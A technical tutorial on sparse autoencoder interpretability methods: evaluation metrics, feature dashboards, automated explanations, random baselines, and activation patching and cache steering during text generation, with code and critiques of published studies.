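The average number of active features, often called L0, measures how sparse the SAE is, but it doesn't show whether a few features are active much of the time. In OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 small, the densest feature was active on about 40% of tokens, and its activation grew stronger towards the end of the text. With k = 512, close to the model's width of 768, the SAEs learned many dense features and became harder to interpret.

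The third check splices the reconstruction into the language model in place of the original activation and measures how much the loss rises. Many papers convert the result into a score, with 0 for replacing the activation with zeros and 1 for leaving it alone. Suppose the original loss is 2.00, the loss with zeros is 12.00 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.18:

```
(12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00) = 0.982
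```

OpenAI's 16-million-feature SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, relative to zeroing the residual stream. But when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. The percentage is high because zeroing the residual stream damages predictions so badly that almost any reconstruction does much better. Researchers should therefore always report the rise in loss alongside the percentage.

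### How the first token distorts the results

The very long activation at the first position, which makes averages over tokens misleading, also inflates variance explained. Take texts of 64 tokens in which the first activation has length 30 and the others have length 1, point in varied directions and average to zero. Suppose the SAE rebuilds the first activation perfectly and leaves 40% of the squared length of the others unexplained:

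| Calculation | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| First token included | 97.3% |
| First token excluded | 60.0% |
| Every activation rescaled to length 1 | 60.6% |

With texts of 512 tokens, the score that includes the first token would fall to 85.5%, although the SAE is no worse. The score also depends on the denominator. If activations have a mean vector of length 3 and a variance of 1, an error of 0.4 gives 60% with the formula above, but 96% if the code doesn't subtract the mean when computing the denominator.

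Including the first token can also change the SAE itself. In the 64-token example, it raises the average squared length from 1 to about 15. Normalising as Anthropic did would then make ordinary activations 3.9 times shorter than intended, so the L1 penalty would act on them 3.9 times as strongly. Rescaling each activation separately, as OpenAI did, avoids this.

In most layers of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the first position had a lower relative error than the others but a larger rise in loss when they spliced in the reconstruction. This is probably because most of the vector's length serves the position's role as an attention sink, and the part that predicts the next token is comparatively small. In the example, an SAE could lose a component of length 1 at the first position with a relative error of only 1/900. The splicing test is worth running both with the first position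 replaced and with it left alone.

The splicing code must also undo the normalisation. For OpenAI's method, with `h` as the original activation:

```python
mu = h.mean(-1, keepdim=True)
size = (h - mu).norm(dim=-1, keepdim=True)
h_new = sae((h - mu) / size) * size + mu
```

Leaving out `* size + mu` produces a vector with the right shape but the wrong length. Even the correct version makes the SAE look slightly better than it is, because it takes the length from the original activation.

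### Newer variants

BatchTopK relaxes the rule that every token gets k features. It keeps the largest outputs across the whole batch, so only the average number per token has to be k. Suppose k is 2 and a batch has two tokens, one with outputs 9, 8, 7 and 1 and the other with 3, 2, 1 and 0. TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first token and 3 and 2 for the second, while BatchTopK keeps 9, 8, 7 and 3. After training, researchers usually switch to a fixed threshold, since a token's features would otherwise depend on the other tokens in the batch. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature from the start.

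Matryoshka SAEs address a different problem. When an SAE has many features, a specific feature can replace a general one on some inputs. A feature for words beginning with L might stop activating on "lion" because another feature already covers lions. Matryoshka training minimizes the sum of the reconstruction errors of nested SAEs, for example ones that use only the first 2,000 features, the first 8,000 and all 32,000. The early features have to reconstruct the activations without the later ones, which encourages them to stay general.

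For Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues combined JumpReLU with Matryoshka training. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps the SAEs detect more useful concepts. The collection also includes sparse models that span several layers. These needed specialised sparse kernels to keep computation growing only linearly with the number of layers (InfoQ, 2026).

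### Cheaper training

An SAE for a small model can now be trained on a single GPU. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used the open-source library dictionary_learning to train SAEs with 73,728 features on Gemma-2-2B. Training each SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one A100. EleutherAI's sparsify is another open-source trainer. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) links to sparsify and estimates that the paper's main experiments on Gemma 2 2B, including SAE training, would take about 30 hours on an A6000. SAELens and Language Model SAEs are alternatives.

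Using less data saves the most. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activations with a baseline trained on 500 million. At 50 million, most scores were close to the baseline, but according to the paper, similar behaviour does not guarantee the same features.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often features reappear across 96 SAEs trained on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 45% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 8% reappeared in at most 5%. As the training data increased from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off above zero. Removing unstable features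 damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Anyone planning to study a single feature in detail should therefore train a second SAE with another seed and check that the feature reappears.

### Comparisons with random models

If SAE features reveal what a language model has learned, an SAE trained on a model with random weights should score much worse. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with the same model before training, and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In a control, they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

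For 100 features from each SAE, a language model wrote a description from example texts, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the feature. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models.

This makes sense if a random network passes on structure that is already in the text. A feature that activates only on one word is easy to describe, and a random network still gives each word its own pattern. Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the models when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models, which suggests more abstract features, but stayed low in random models.

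According to a commenter in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* who summarised replies from interpretability researchers, the researchers accepted the results but thought they were partly due to the pipeline for describing features. Earlier studies of one-layer language models and chess-playing models had also found clear differences between trained and random models. Gerasimov and colleagues later found high description scores on a random GPT-2 as well, but the features did not reappear with other seeds. Checking whether features reappear across seeds may therefore reveal problems that description scores miss.

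### Comparisons with random SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE instead. In one baseline, the decoder directions stayed at their random starting values, and in another, the encoder directions did. A "soft-frozen" decoder could move, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with k = 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds:

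| SAE | Variance explained | Probe on 1 feature | Probe on 5 features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The probe columns show how accurately concepts such as sentiment can be recognised from the best one or five features; guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others. On automated descriptions, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

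The paper overstates its results when it concludes that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. Its headline numbers come from the best baseline for each measure, and no single baseline comes close to full training on all of them. Across the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-feature probes and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

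The soft-frozen decoder's directions are also not entirely random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any feature at right angles to that value. Among 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically reach only about 0.09. Tightening the limit from 0.8 to 0.95 reduces the possible similarity from 0.6 to 0.31, but the single-feature probe score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the causal editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The completely frozen decoder is the cleaner test, and its score of 0.69 on single-feature probes is the most worrying result. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

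A test on artificial data shows that good reconstruction isn't enough either. Korznikov and colleagues built 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all common ones, while TopK recovered 43%. TopK's advantage did not hold on Gemma, where its frozen versions were again competitive. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike those in a real model.

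Some benchmarks favour untrained SAEs. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), a study of image models, an untrained SAE beat trained ones on CKNNA, a measure of whether two representations give inputs the same nearest neighbours. Chanin (2026) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that two scores in the standard suite SAEBench fell during training when calculated with 500 features. Both scores measure how selective the effect on a classifier is when features are removed.

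Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On several benchmarks, a different version scored best with each seed. Reconstruction error distinguished SAEs most reliably, but the artificial data show that an SAE can have low error even when most of its features are wrong. A small gain on one benchmark with one seed is therefore weak evidence for a new training method.

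The most informative controls for an SAE on a small model are a second seed, a frozen decoder and a language model with random weights. At 12 GPU-hours per run, all three take about 36 GPU-hours. Repeating the full run for an SAE the size of OpenAI's would take far too much compute, but running the same controls on a smaller SAE for the same layer would still show which scores depend on training.

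## Feature dashboards: finding the text that activates each feature most

Training gives each SAE feature an index number and a direction, but doesn't show what the feature responds to. To find out, a researcher runs a large body of text through the language model and the SAE, then reads the passages where the feature was most active. A dashboard is a page that collects these passages for one feature, along with some statistics. Templeton and colleagues published dashboards for Claude 3 Sonnet, and Gao and colleagues did so for their 16-million-feature SAE on GPT-4. For open models, the main public collection is Neuronpedia, a website where users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors.

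Neuronpedia's pages are based on Anthropic's design. Callum McDougall reproduced that design in the open-source library sae_vis, which *Announcing Neuronpedia* names as the source of the site's dashboards. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024) adapts the library for larger jobs.

### What a dashboard contains

| Part | How the program produces it |
|---|---|
| Top examples | keeps the highest activations in the corpus and fetches the text around them |
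| Weaker examples | samples at random from ranges between the maximum and zero |
| Histogram | counts the non-zero activations by strength |
| Density | divides the number of tokens that activate the feature by the number of all tokens |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | multiplies the feature's direction by the unembedding |

The first four parts depend on the corpus, and the last depends only on the weights:

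```
token scores = (d * w) W_U
```

Here d is the feature's direction (minus its mean, if the model uses layer normalisation), w is the scale of the final normalisation, and W_U is the unembedding. The formula leaves out what later layers do with the feature, so it works better for some features than for others. One feature on Neuronpedia has its highest scores, about 2.1, for "Dashboard" and "dashboard", with and without a leading space. Neuronpedia labels another, from layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B, "various elements and attributes of software package documentation", but its top tokens include "å±ĭ" (the tokenizer's byte notation for 屋, a Chinese character meaning "house"), "ENCH" and ".fil", and no score exceeds 0.10. These tokens do little to support the label, though the feature may act through later layers. Gao and colleagues' viewer also includes ablation effects, which measure how the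 output changes when the feature is removed. These include the effects of later layers but require running the model.

The Llama feature has a density of 0.005%. Its dashboard used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens, about 3.1 million tokens in total, so the feature activated on roughly 157 tokens. A feature with a density of 0.000% isn't necessarily dead. Neuronpedia lists that density for a Gemma Scope 2 feature after 238,145 prompts of 512 tokens, but because the figure is rounded, the feature could have activated on up to about 600 tokens.

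### Keeping 20 places per feature

The program only needs one pass through the corpus to find the top examples:

1. Run a batch of text through the model and the SAE, and set the activations at padding tokens to zero.
2. Find each feature's 20 highest activations in the batch.
3. Combine them with the feature's list from earlier batches and keep the highest 20.
4. After the last batch, look up the text at the saved locations.

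For a small SAE, the code is short:

```python
best = torch.zeros(n, 20)
place = torch.full((n, 20), -1)

for start, acts, keep in batches:              # acts: (tokens, n)
    acts = acts.float().masked_fill(~keep[:, None], 0)
    value, row = acts.T.topk(20, dim=1)
    value = torch.cat([best, value], dim=1)
    row = torch.cat([place, start + row], dim=1)
    best, order = value.topk(20, dim=1)
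    place = row.gather(1, order)
```

`start` is the number of tokens in all earlier batches, and `keep` marks the tokens to include. Entries still at zero at the end are unfilled slots rather than examples.

Each entry takes 12 bytes: 4 for the activation and 8 for the location. For an SAE with 16 million features and a corpus of a billion tokens, the options compare as follows:

| What the program stores | Calculation | Size |
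|---|---|---|
| Every activation, in 16 bits | 16 million × 1 billion × 2 bytes | 32 PB |
| Non-zero activations, 32 per token | 1 billion × 32 × 8 bytes | 256 GB |
| Top 20 per feature | 16 million × 20 × 12 bytes | 3.84 GB |

The second option is practical for a corpus of this size and lets researchers calculate new statistics later without rerunning the model. But its storage grows with the corpus, while the top-20 lists stay at 3.84 GB.

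With 16 million features, even one batch of dense activations is too large for memory. The program instead takes the active features at each token and discards any activation below the feature's current 20th place. Most activations fail this test. If they arrive in random order, the nth has a 20/n chance of entering the list, so the expected number of entries over N activations is about:

```
20 × (1 + ln(N / 20))
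```

With 32 active features per token, the average feature activates 2,000 times in a billion tokens, and only about 112 of those activations ever enter its list of top activations.

Rare features determine how large the corpus has to be. A feature that activates once in 10 million tokens would activate about 100 times in a billion tokens. In a run of 3.1 million tokens, a feature that activates once in a million would activate only about three times, so its "top examples" would be all of its examples.

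Dashboards usually colour every token in a passage by the feature's activation, so the program has to save the activations on neighbouring tokens or recompute them. Recomputing them requires running the model on the original context from its first token. A 24-token snippet on its own gives different activations because the model can't attend to the text that came before it.

### Merging lists and removing duplicates

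Several workers can each process part of the corpus and merge their lists of top activations at the end. Suppose each list holds two activations. One worker finds activations of 9, 7 and 4 and keeps 9 and 7, while another finds 8 and 3 and keeps both. The merged list is 9 and 8, the same list a single worker would have produced from the whole corpus. The discarded 4 could not have been in the overall top two, because the same worker had already found two higher activations.

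Alternatively, the workers can divide the features among themselves, which makes merging unnecessary. SAEDashboard processes features in groups, with 64 per group in its example. An SAE with 131,072 features would need 2,048 groups, so a program should cache the language model's activations instead of rerunning the model for each group. Caching Llama-3.1-8B's activations on 3.1 million tokens would take about 26 GB.

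Activations often tie in bf16, and the order of the workers can then affect the result. Gao and colleagues found a feature in GPT-2 small whose most common activations lie between 14.6 and 14.8, a range that contains only three bf16 values. Breaking ties by location makes the list reproducible.

One long document can fill all 20 places in a feature's list of top examples, especially if it repeats a phrase. Taking only the feature's highest activation in each document before choosing the top 20 prevents this. Removing the repeats afterwards could leave a single example, because the other documents would already be missing from the list.

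Copies of the same page under different addresses need a separate check. The program can store a hash (a short number calculated from the text) of the tokens around each activation and keep only one entry per hash. An 8-byte hash raises the total to 6.4 GB. This check catches exact copies but misses passages that differ by even one word, so it helps to remove near-duplicates from the corpus beforehand.

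### Sampling weaker activations

Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 tokens, 900 times with strength 1 and 100 times with strength 10. The top 20 examples all have strength 10, while a random sample of 20 would contain about 18 weak ones. Templeton and colleagues show the strongest examples and random samples from ranges spaced evenly between the maximum and zero. Readers can then see how the text changes with strength, but they can't tell how common each range is unless the dashboard also gives the share of activations in that range.

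A program can sample a range without storing everything in it. It gives each activation a random number and keeps the five activations with the highest random numbers. This is the same algorithm as before, with the random number in place of the activation, so the lists from several workers merge in the same way. With ten ranges and five samples each, 16 million features take:

```
16 million × 10 × 5 × 12 bytes = 9.6 GB
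```

The ranges depend on the feature's maximum, which is available only after the first pass. A second pass can then collect the samples and count the activations in each range. These counts also provide the histogram.

### Errors that produce plausible lists

**Shifted locations.** Suppose the program drops the first token of every 128-token prompt, joins the remaining 127 into one long row, and later divides each location by 128 to find its prompt. The highlight falls one token too early in the first prompt and eight tokens too early in the eighth, and by the 200th it lands in a different prompt. A one-token shift can be harder to notice, because it can make a feature for "Bridge" seem to respond to the related word "Gate". To catch shifts of either size, the researcher can rerun a few of the saved contexts and check that the activation at each saved location matches the stored value,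 apart from rounding.

The activation vector at the first position is so long that a feature that barely matches it can still have a larger value there than on the text it responds to, unless the SAE rescales each vector. For example, a cosine similarity of 0.05 with a vector of length 3,000 gives 150, while a similarity of 0.5 with a vector of length 100 gives 50. Excluding the first position avoids this problem but also hides features that are about that position, so those need separate dashboards. Padding can fill the list of top examples in a similar way if it isn't masked.

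Dashboards built from short prompts can miss activations that depend on longer contexts. One SAE on Neuronpedia has a listed context size of 1,024 tokens, but its dashboards use prompts of 128 tokens. A feature that responds to a passage repeated after 500 tokens can't activate in a prompt that short. Gao and colleagues thought their 64-token contexts might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

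Templeton and colleagues collected their text examples from two public datasets, The Pile and Common Crawl, rather than from Anthropic's internal training data. They warn that these datasets contain no conversations in Claude's chat format, so the examples may not clearly show what chat-related features do. The Gemma Scope 2 dashboard instead uses two collections of conversations. If the SAE was trained on other kinds of text, it is worth measuring its reconstruction error on the dashboard corpus before interpreting the examples.

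### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is called "Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all of its strongest activations are on references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested this name, and those of three other features chosen for their simple interpretations, on about 1,000 activations each. Claude 3 Opus rated each activation from 0 (the feature was irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identified the highlighted words). Strong activations fitted the names very well, but weak ones less so. For example, the bridge feature responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, and a transport infrastructure feature responded weakly to instructions about which holes to use when assembling mechanical parts.

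Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, objected that the names seemed reliable only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 on the paper's plots, and most activations fall below that. If so, the name describes the feature's strongest activations but not its typical ones. Burget also doubted that a feature labelled "Rwanda" deserved the name, since it didn't activate on the word "Rwanda".

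Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for the weak activations. Activation strength may represent the model's confidence, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas. The SAE may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the feature's name may be slightly wrong. The researchers argue that strong activations matter most because they have the largest effect on the model. They also report that setting weak activations to zero can make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

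Both sides can be right about the same feature. In the invented example, strong activations make up 10% of all activations but 53% of their summed strength. Gao and colleagues measure a feature's importance by its average squared activation, which approximates its effect on reconstruction error. By that measure, strong activations account for 92% of the feature's importance. A name based on top examples is therefore a reasonable guide to what the feature contributes to the reconstruction, but a poor guide for a monitor that raises an alarm whenever the feature is active, because weak activations would cause 90% of the alarms.

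For some features, the top examples may reveal little about the rest. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues repeatedly found a feature that was active on about 20% of tokens. Its strongest activations came from repetitive text, such as lists of dates or chess moves, but random activations looked unrelated and uninterpretable. They also judged that a large fraction of random activations in GPT-4 were not specific enough to one meaning, and hoped that better methods and larger SAEs would help.

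### One neuron in several corpora

The choice of corpus can change even the apparent meaning of the strongest activations. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, an early language model from Google that turns a sentence into vectors. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model and listed the ten that most activated each neuron in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences depended on the dataset:

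| Dataset | Top sentences |
|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | ask about the meaning of songs |
| Wikipedia passages for question answering | begin with a date and describe an event |
| Novels | describe people taking out an object |

Two annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing which lists were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' lists, compared with 14% of the lists of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets. Lists for random directions in BERT's activation space also contained patterns 82% of the time, so a clear pattern isn't evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning.

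Bolukbasi and colleagues trace this illusion to the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The furthest point in any direction therefore tends to fall in a cluster of similar sentences, which differs between datasets. Unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. In the Quora data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most distant 1% of sentences filled 48% of all the places, but removing them did not eliminate the illusion.

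The study looked at neurons and used one vector per sentence, so its figures don't carry over directly to SAEs. Training pushes SAE features to be zero on most tokens, whereas a BERT neuron has some value for every sentence, and its top ten are only the high end of a continuous range. But the same test works for SAEs if a researcher builds separate top-20 lists from web text, code and conversations, and trusts a feature's name more when all three lists support it. A feature for Python errors may not activate at all on a collection of novels, which doesn't contradict its name. But if a feature responds strongly to Python errors in one corpus and to wedding speeches in another, it needs a broader name or further study.

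### Scoring automated explanations

Nobody can read millions of dashboards, so researchers ask a language model to explain each feature from its examples. They can then test the explanation on held-out examples, which the model didn't see when writing it. In one common method, a model uses the explanation to predict the feature's activation at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus explain 100 random SAE features and 100 random neurons and predict their held-out activations. The features scored significantly higher on average. The yes-or-no test that Heap and colleagues used on trained and random models takes less compute.

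Held-out examples should come from different documents, since another sentence from the same page may be nearly the same. The inactive examples should include texts that fit the explanation but don't activate the feature, to show whether the explanation is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" received a high score. If a corpus contained 1,000 uses of "stop" and 50 of them activated the feature, that explanation would have 100% recall but only 5% precision. With random texts as the inactive examples, it would still look almost perfect, because few of them would contain "stop".

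Gao and colleagues measured both precision and recall with little compute by adapting Neuron to Graph, a method that writes explanations as token patterns with wildcards. It takes up to 16 random non-zero activations and finds the shortest piece of text before each that still produces at least half the original activation. It then replaces tokens one at a time to see which matter. Recall is measured on another 16 activations. Because the samples are random, the scores also reflect weak activations. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another scored 0.06 and 0.05. The method can't express an abstract idea, so a low score may reflect its limits instead of the feature's.

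The range from which the test examples come can change the score as much as the explanation does. Take the invented feature again, and suppose an explanation is right for 90% of its strong activations and 20% of its weak ones:

| Test | Score |
|---|---|
| Top examples only | 90% |
| Equal numbers of strong and weak examples | 55% |
| Random activations | 27% |
| Random activations, weighted by squared strength | 84% |

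A separate score for each range, along with the range's share of activations, avoids having to choose one of these numbers.

Neuronpedia's explanations often rely on the examples that activate a feature most strongly. One of its methods gives the explaining model 24 tokens around the maximum activation, the token with that activation, and the ten tokens the feature promotes most. In May 2025, the site also added the promoted tokens to a method that OpenAI had published in 2023. Including these tokens can help explain a feature whose effect is clearer than its cause, but the explanation may then describe what the feature promotes and score badly as a description of the text that activates it.

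The Llama feature labelled as software documentation has no score. In the list of recent explanations for a newer Neuronpedia method, one entry contains the explaining model's working notes, cut off mid-word, instead of an explanation. A scoring step would probably have caught this.

Cost is no longer a good reason to skip automated interpretation. EleutherAI estimated that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the Llama price, 16 million features would cost about $14,000. Llama's explanations were somewhat worse, so a team could use Llama for every feature and then pay for a stronger model, more test examples and a second corpus for the few features on which its conclusions depend.

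## Patching and steering while the model writes

A dashboard shows which texts activate a feature, but to find out how the feature affects the model's writing, a researcher has to change activations during generation. The model stores keys and values in a cache during each forward pass and reads them in all later ones, so a single edit can keep affecting the text after the hook is removed.

### Six prompt tokens and three new ones

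Take GPT-2 small, a prompt of six tokens at positions 0 to 5, and a hook that adds a steering vector to the output of layer `h[6]`. Writing three new tokens takes three forward passes:

| Pass | Input positions | Tensor the hook receives | New token's position | Positions in the cache afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (prefill) | 0–5 | (1, 6, 768) | 6 | 0–5 |
| 2 (decode) | 6 | (1, 1, 768) | 7 | 0–6 |
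| 3 (decode) | 7 | (1, 1, 768) | 8 | 0–7 |

The token at position 8 goes through the model only if the model continues writing. A hook that records activations during generation has to add each slice to a list, as Desai and colleagues do, and join the slices at the end.

Each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream that enters it. Layers `h[0]` to `h[6]` compute theirs before the edit, so their keys and values change only if steering makes the model write different tokens. In `h[7]`, the edit changes the keys and values only at the positions the hook edited. From `h[8]` on, it also changes them at later positions, because attention in `h[7]` has moved information there from the edited positions.

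The researcher can steer the prompt, the generated tokens or both:

| | Prompt only | Generated tokens only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entries in the `h[7]` cache after pass 1 | 0–5 | none | 0–5 |
| After pass 2 | 0–5 | 6 | 0–6 |
| After pass 3 | 0–5 | 6–7 | 0–7 |
| First new token that steering can change | 6 | 7 | 6 |

Steering only the generated tokens can't change the first new token, because the model computes it from the last prompt position, so this kind of steering has no effect on a multiple-choice test in which the model answers with a single letter.

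The policies also differ in how many positions they edit over a long text. Prompt-only steering edits only the original six, so after 100 new tokens the model's attention is divided among those six and about 100 unedited positions. Under the other two policies, the number of edited positions grows with every token. The same strength c can therefore be too weak under one policy and too strong under another.

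### The same hook without a cache

With `use_cache=False`, the model processes the whole text again for every new token. The hook then receives tensors with 6, 7 and 8 positions, and earlier edits disappear unless the hook repeats them. This table shows which positions carry a direct edit when the model chooses the third new token:

| What the hook edits | With the cache | Without it |
|---|---|---|
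| Every position it receives | 0–7 | 0–7 |
| Every position, if the input is longer than one token | 0–5 | 0–7 |
| Every position, if the input is exactly one token | 6–7 | none |
| The last position, `h[:, -1]` | 5–7 | 7 |
| Every position, but only on the first call | 0–5 | none |

Only the first rule gives the same experiment both ways. The others depend on how the program splits the text into forward passes. It is safer to choose tokens by their position in the text, which this hook tracks with a counter:

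```python
n = inputs.input_ids.shape[1]          # 6 prompt tokens
start = 0                              # position of the next input token

def steer_prompt(module, args, output):
    global start
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output
    pos = torch.arange(start, start + h.shape[1], device=h.device)
    start += h.shape[1]
    h[:, pos < n] += c * v             # in place, so no return value
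```

To test it, the researcher can generate text with the cache, then run the finished text through the model in one pass without it:

```python
handle = layer.register_forward_hook(steer_prompt)
try:
    with torch.no_grad():
        out = model.generate(**inputs, max_new_tokens=3, do_sample=False,
                             return_dict_in_generate=True, output_logits=True)
        start = 0
        full = model(out.sequences[:, :-1], use_cache=False).logits
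finally:
    handle.remove()

cached = torch.stack(out.logits, dim=1)                # (1, 3, 50257)
print((cached - full[:, n - 1:]).abs().amax(dim=-1))   # one per new token
```

Reusing the finished text ensures that both runs process the same tokens, even if rounding would have changed one. In fp32, all three differences should be tiny. With the rule "longer than one token", the first is tiny and the other two are large. With `h[:, -1]`, all three are large. A mismatch shows that the two runs are different experiments, but not which one is right. If the logits differ even without a hook, the fault is probably in the mask or the position numbers.

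### A patch for the prompt only

*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) tested Qwen3 models, which can write out their reasoning before they answer, on 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Turning this thinking on changed 10–20% of prompts from pass to fail or the reverse. It tended to help with "Planning" instructions, such as reaching a word count, and to hurt performance on "Precision" instructions, such as using no commas.

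To find out whether the difference was already present before the model wrote anything, Senthil Kumar saved activations from the prompt in the mode that passed. A hook copied them into the failing mode, one layer and component at a time, and the model then wrote a new answer of up to 4,096 tokens. The hook ran in every forward pass but changed the activations only if the input was not exactly one token long:

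```
patched[:, :min_len, :] = cached[:, :min_len, :]
```

Here `min_len` is the length of the shorter prompt. Without the length test, this line would also run in the decode phase, where `patched` has only one position. If `min_len` stayed at 20, PyTorch would raise an error because 20 vectors don't fit into one position. But if the code shortened the slice to fit the input, it would silently replace each new token's activation with that of the first prompt token. In the last layer's residual stream, this would give the same logits at every step, so the model would repeat a single token.

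The length test suits ordinary generation from chat prompts, but it fails in other settings. If the slice adapts to the input, these are the results:

| Setting | Input lengths | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One-token prompt | 1 | The hook never patches |
| 17-token prompt in chunks of 8 | 8, 8, 1 | The second chunk receives activations from positions 0–7, and the last token receives none |
| A small model drafts tokens and the large one checks several at once | for example, 4 | The hook overwrites generated tokens |
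| Second user message, with the first turn in the cache | length of the message | The new message receives activations from the start of the old prompt |

A position counter is enough for all of these except the drafted tokens. For those, the code must also move the counter back whenever the large model rejects some of them.

The study has a more serious problem, which the length test can't detect. The prompt with thinking off is the same as the prompt with thinking on, plus an empty thinking block at the end. The patch stops at the length of the shorter prompt, so it covers only tokens that the two prompts share. Those tokens can't attend to the block that follows them, so their activations are the same in both modes, apart from rounding, and patching them has almost no effect.

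Even so, Senthil Kumar reports that the average patch restored 32–58% of the failed Precision instructions and 14–40% of the Planning ones, depending on model size. The rates barely depended on what the hook patched. In the 4-billion-parameter model, patching attention, the MLP or the residual stream restored 40.0% of the failed Planning instructions in each case. When at least one attention or MLP patch restored an instruction, 77–78% of such patches did so on average.

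This pattern suggests that running the model again changed the answer, whatever the patch. Rounding in bf16 can change a token somewhere in a long answer, and a single comma decides whether the answer passes. Without a baseline for how often a failed prompt passes when rerun without a patch, the gap between the two groups is weak evidence about what the prompt's activations contain. To be able to transfer a difference, a patch would have to pair the last tokens of the two prompts, since the model starts writing from there.

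### Editing the cache once

Instead of editing the residual stream in every pass, a researcher can edit the cache directly. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, did this to make small models reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts whose worked examples either included the reasoning or gave only the answer. They then averaged the difference between the keys at the last token of each pair, and did the same for the values. After prefill, they added the results to one position of the cache, in every layer:

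```
K' = K + c_k S_k
V' = V + c_v S_v
```

The edit belongs at the last prompt token, which is position 5 in the six-token example. The pass that computes that token's keys and values also determines the first new token, so an edit made after the pass can't affect that new token. Belitsky and colleagues therefore add a neutral token, such as a line break, at position 6. The program processes positions 0 to 5, edits the cache at position 5, and then processes the line break, which attends to the edited entry. Every token the model writes can then reflect the edit. For a fair comparison, the baseline prompt needs the same line break.

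The team compared this with ordinary steering of a single middle layer at each generated token. The table shows accuracy with greedy decoding for six models from 360 million to 8 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Models on which cache steering was better | Average difference | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 5 of 6 | +2.0 points | +5.0 | −0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 6 of 6 | +1.6 | +3.2 | none |
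| PIQA (everyday physics) | 5 of 6 | +1.2 | +2.6 | −1.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 3 of 6 | −0.5 | +2.6 | −5.8 |

Cache steering beat the unsteered model in 20 of the 24 combinations, but in only 14 when the program sampled tokens at random. It beat the instruction "Let's think step by step" in 13. The gains are modest on some benchmarks and absent on arithmetic, where step-by-step reasoning should help most.

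The experiment can't show that editing once caused the improvement, because the methods also differ in how many layers and which positions they edit. The team also tuned cache steering more, varying the number of prompt pairs and worked examples for it but fixing both for ordinary steering.

Belitsky and colleagues argue that a one-time edit is more stable because the steering doesn't build up across layers and tokens. The edited entry does stay fixed, but new tokens still attend to it in every layer and pass its influence on through their own keys and values.

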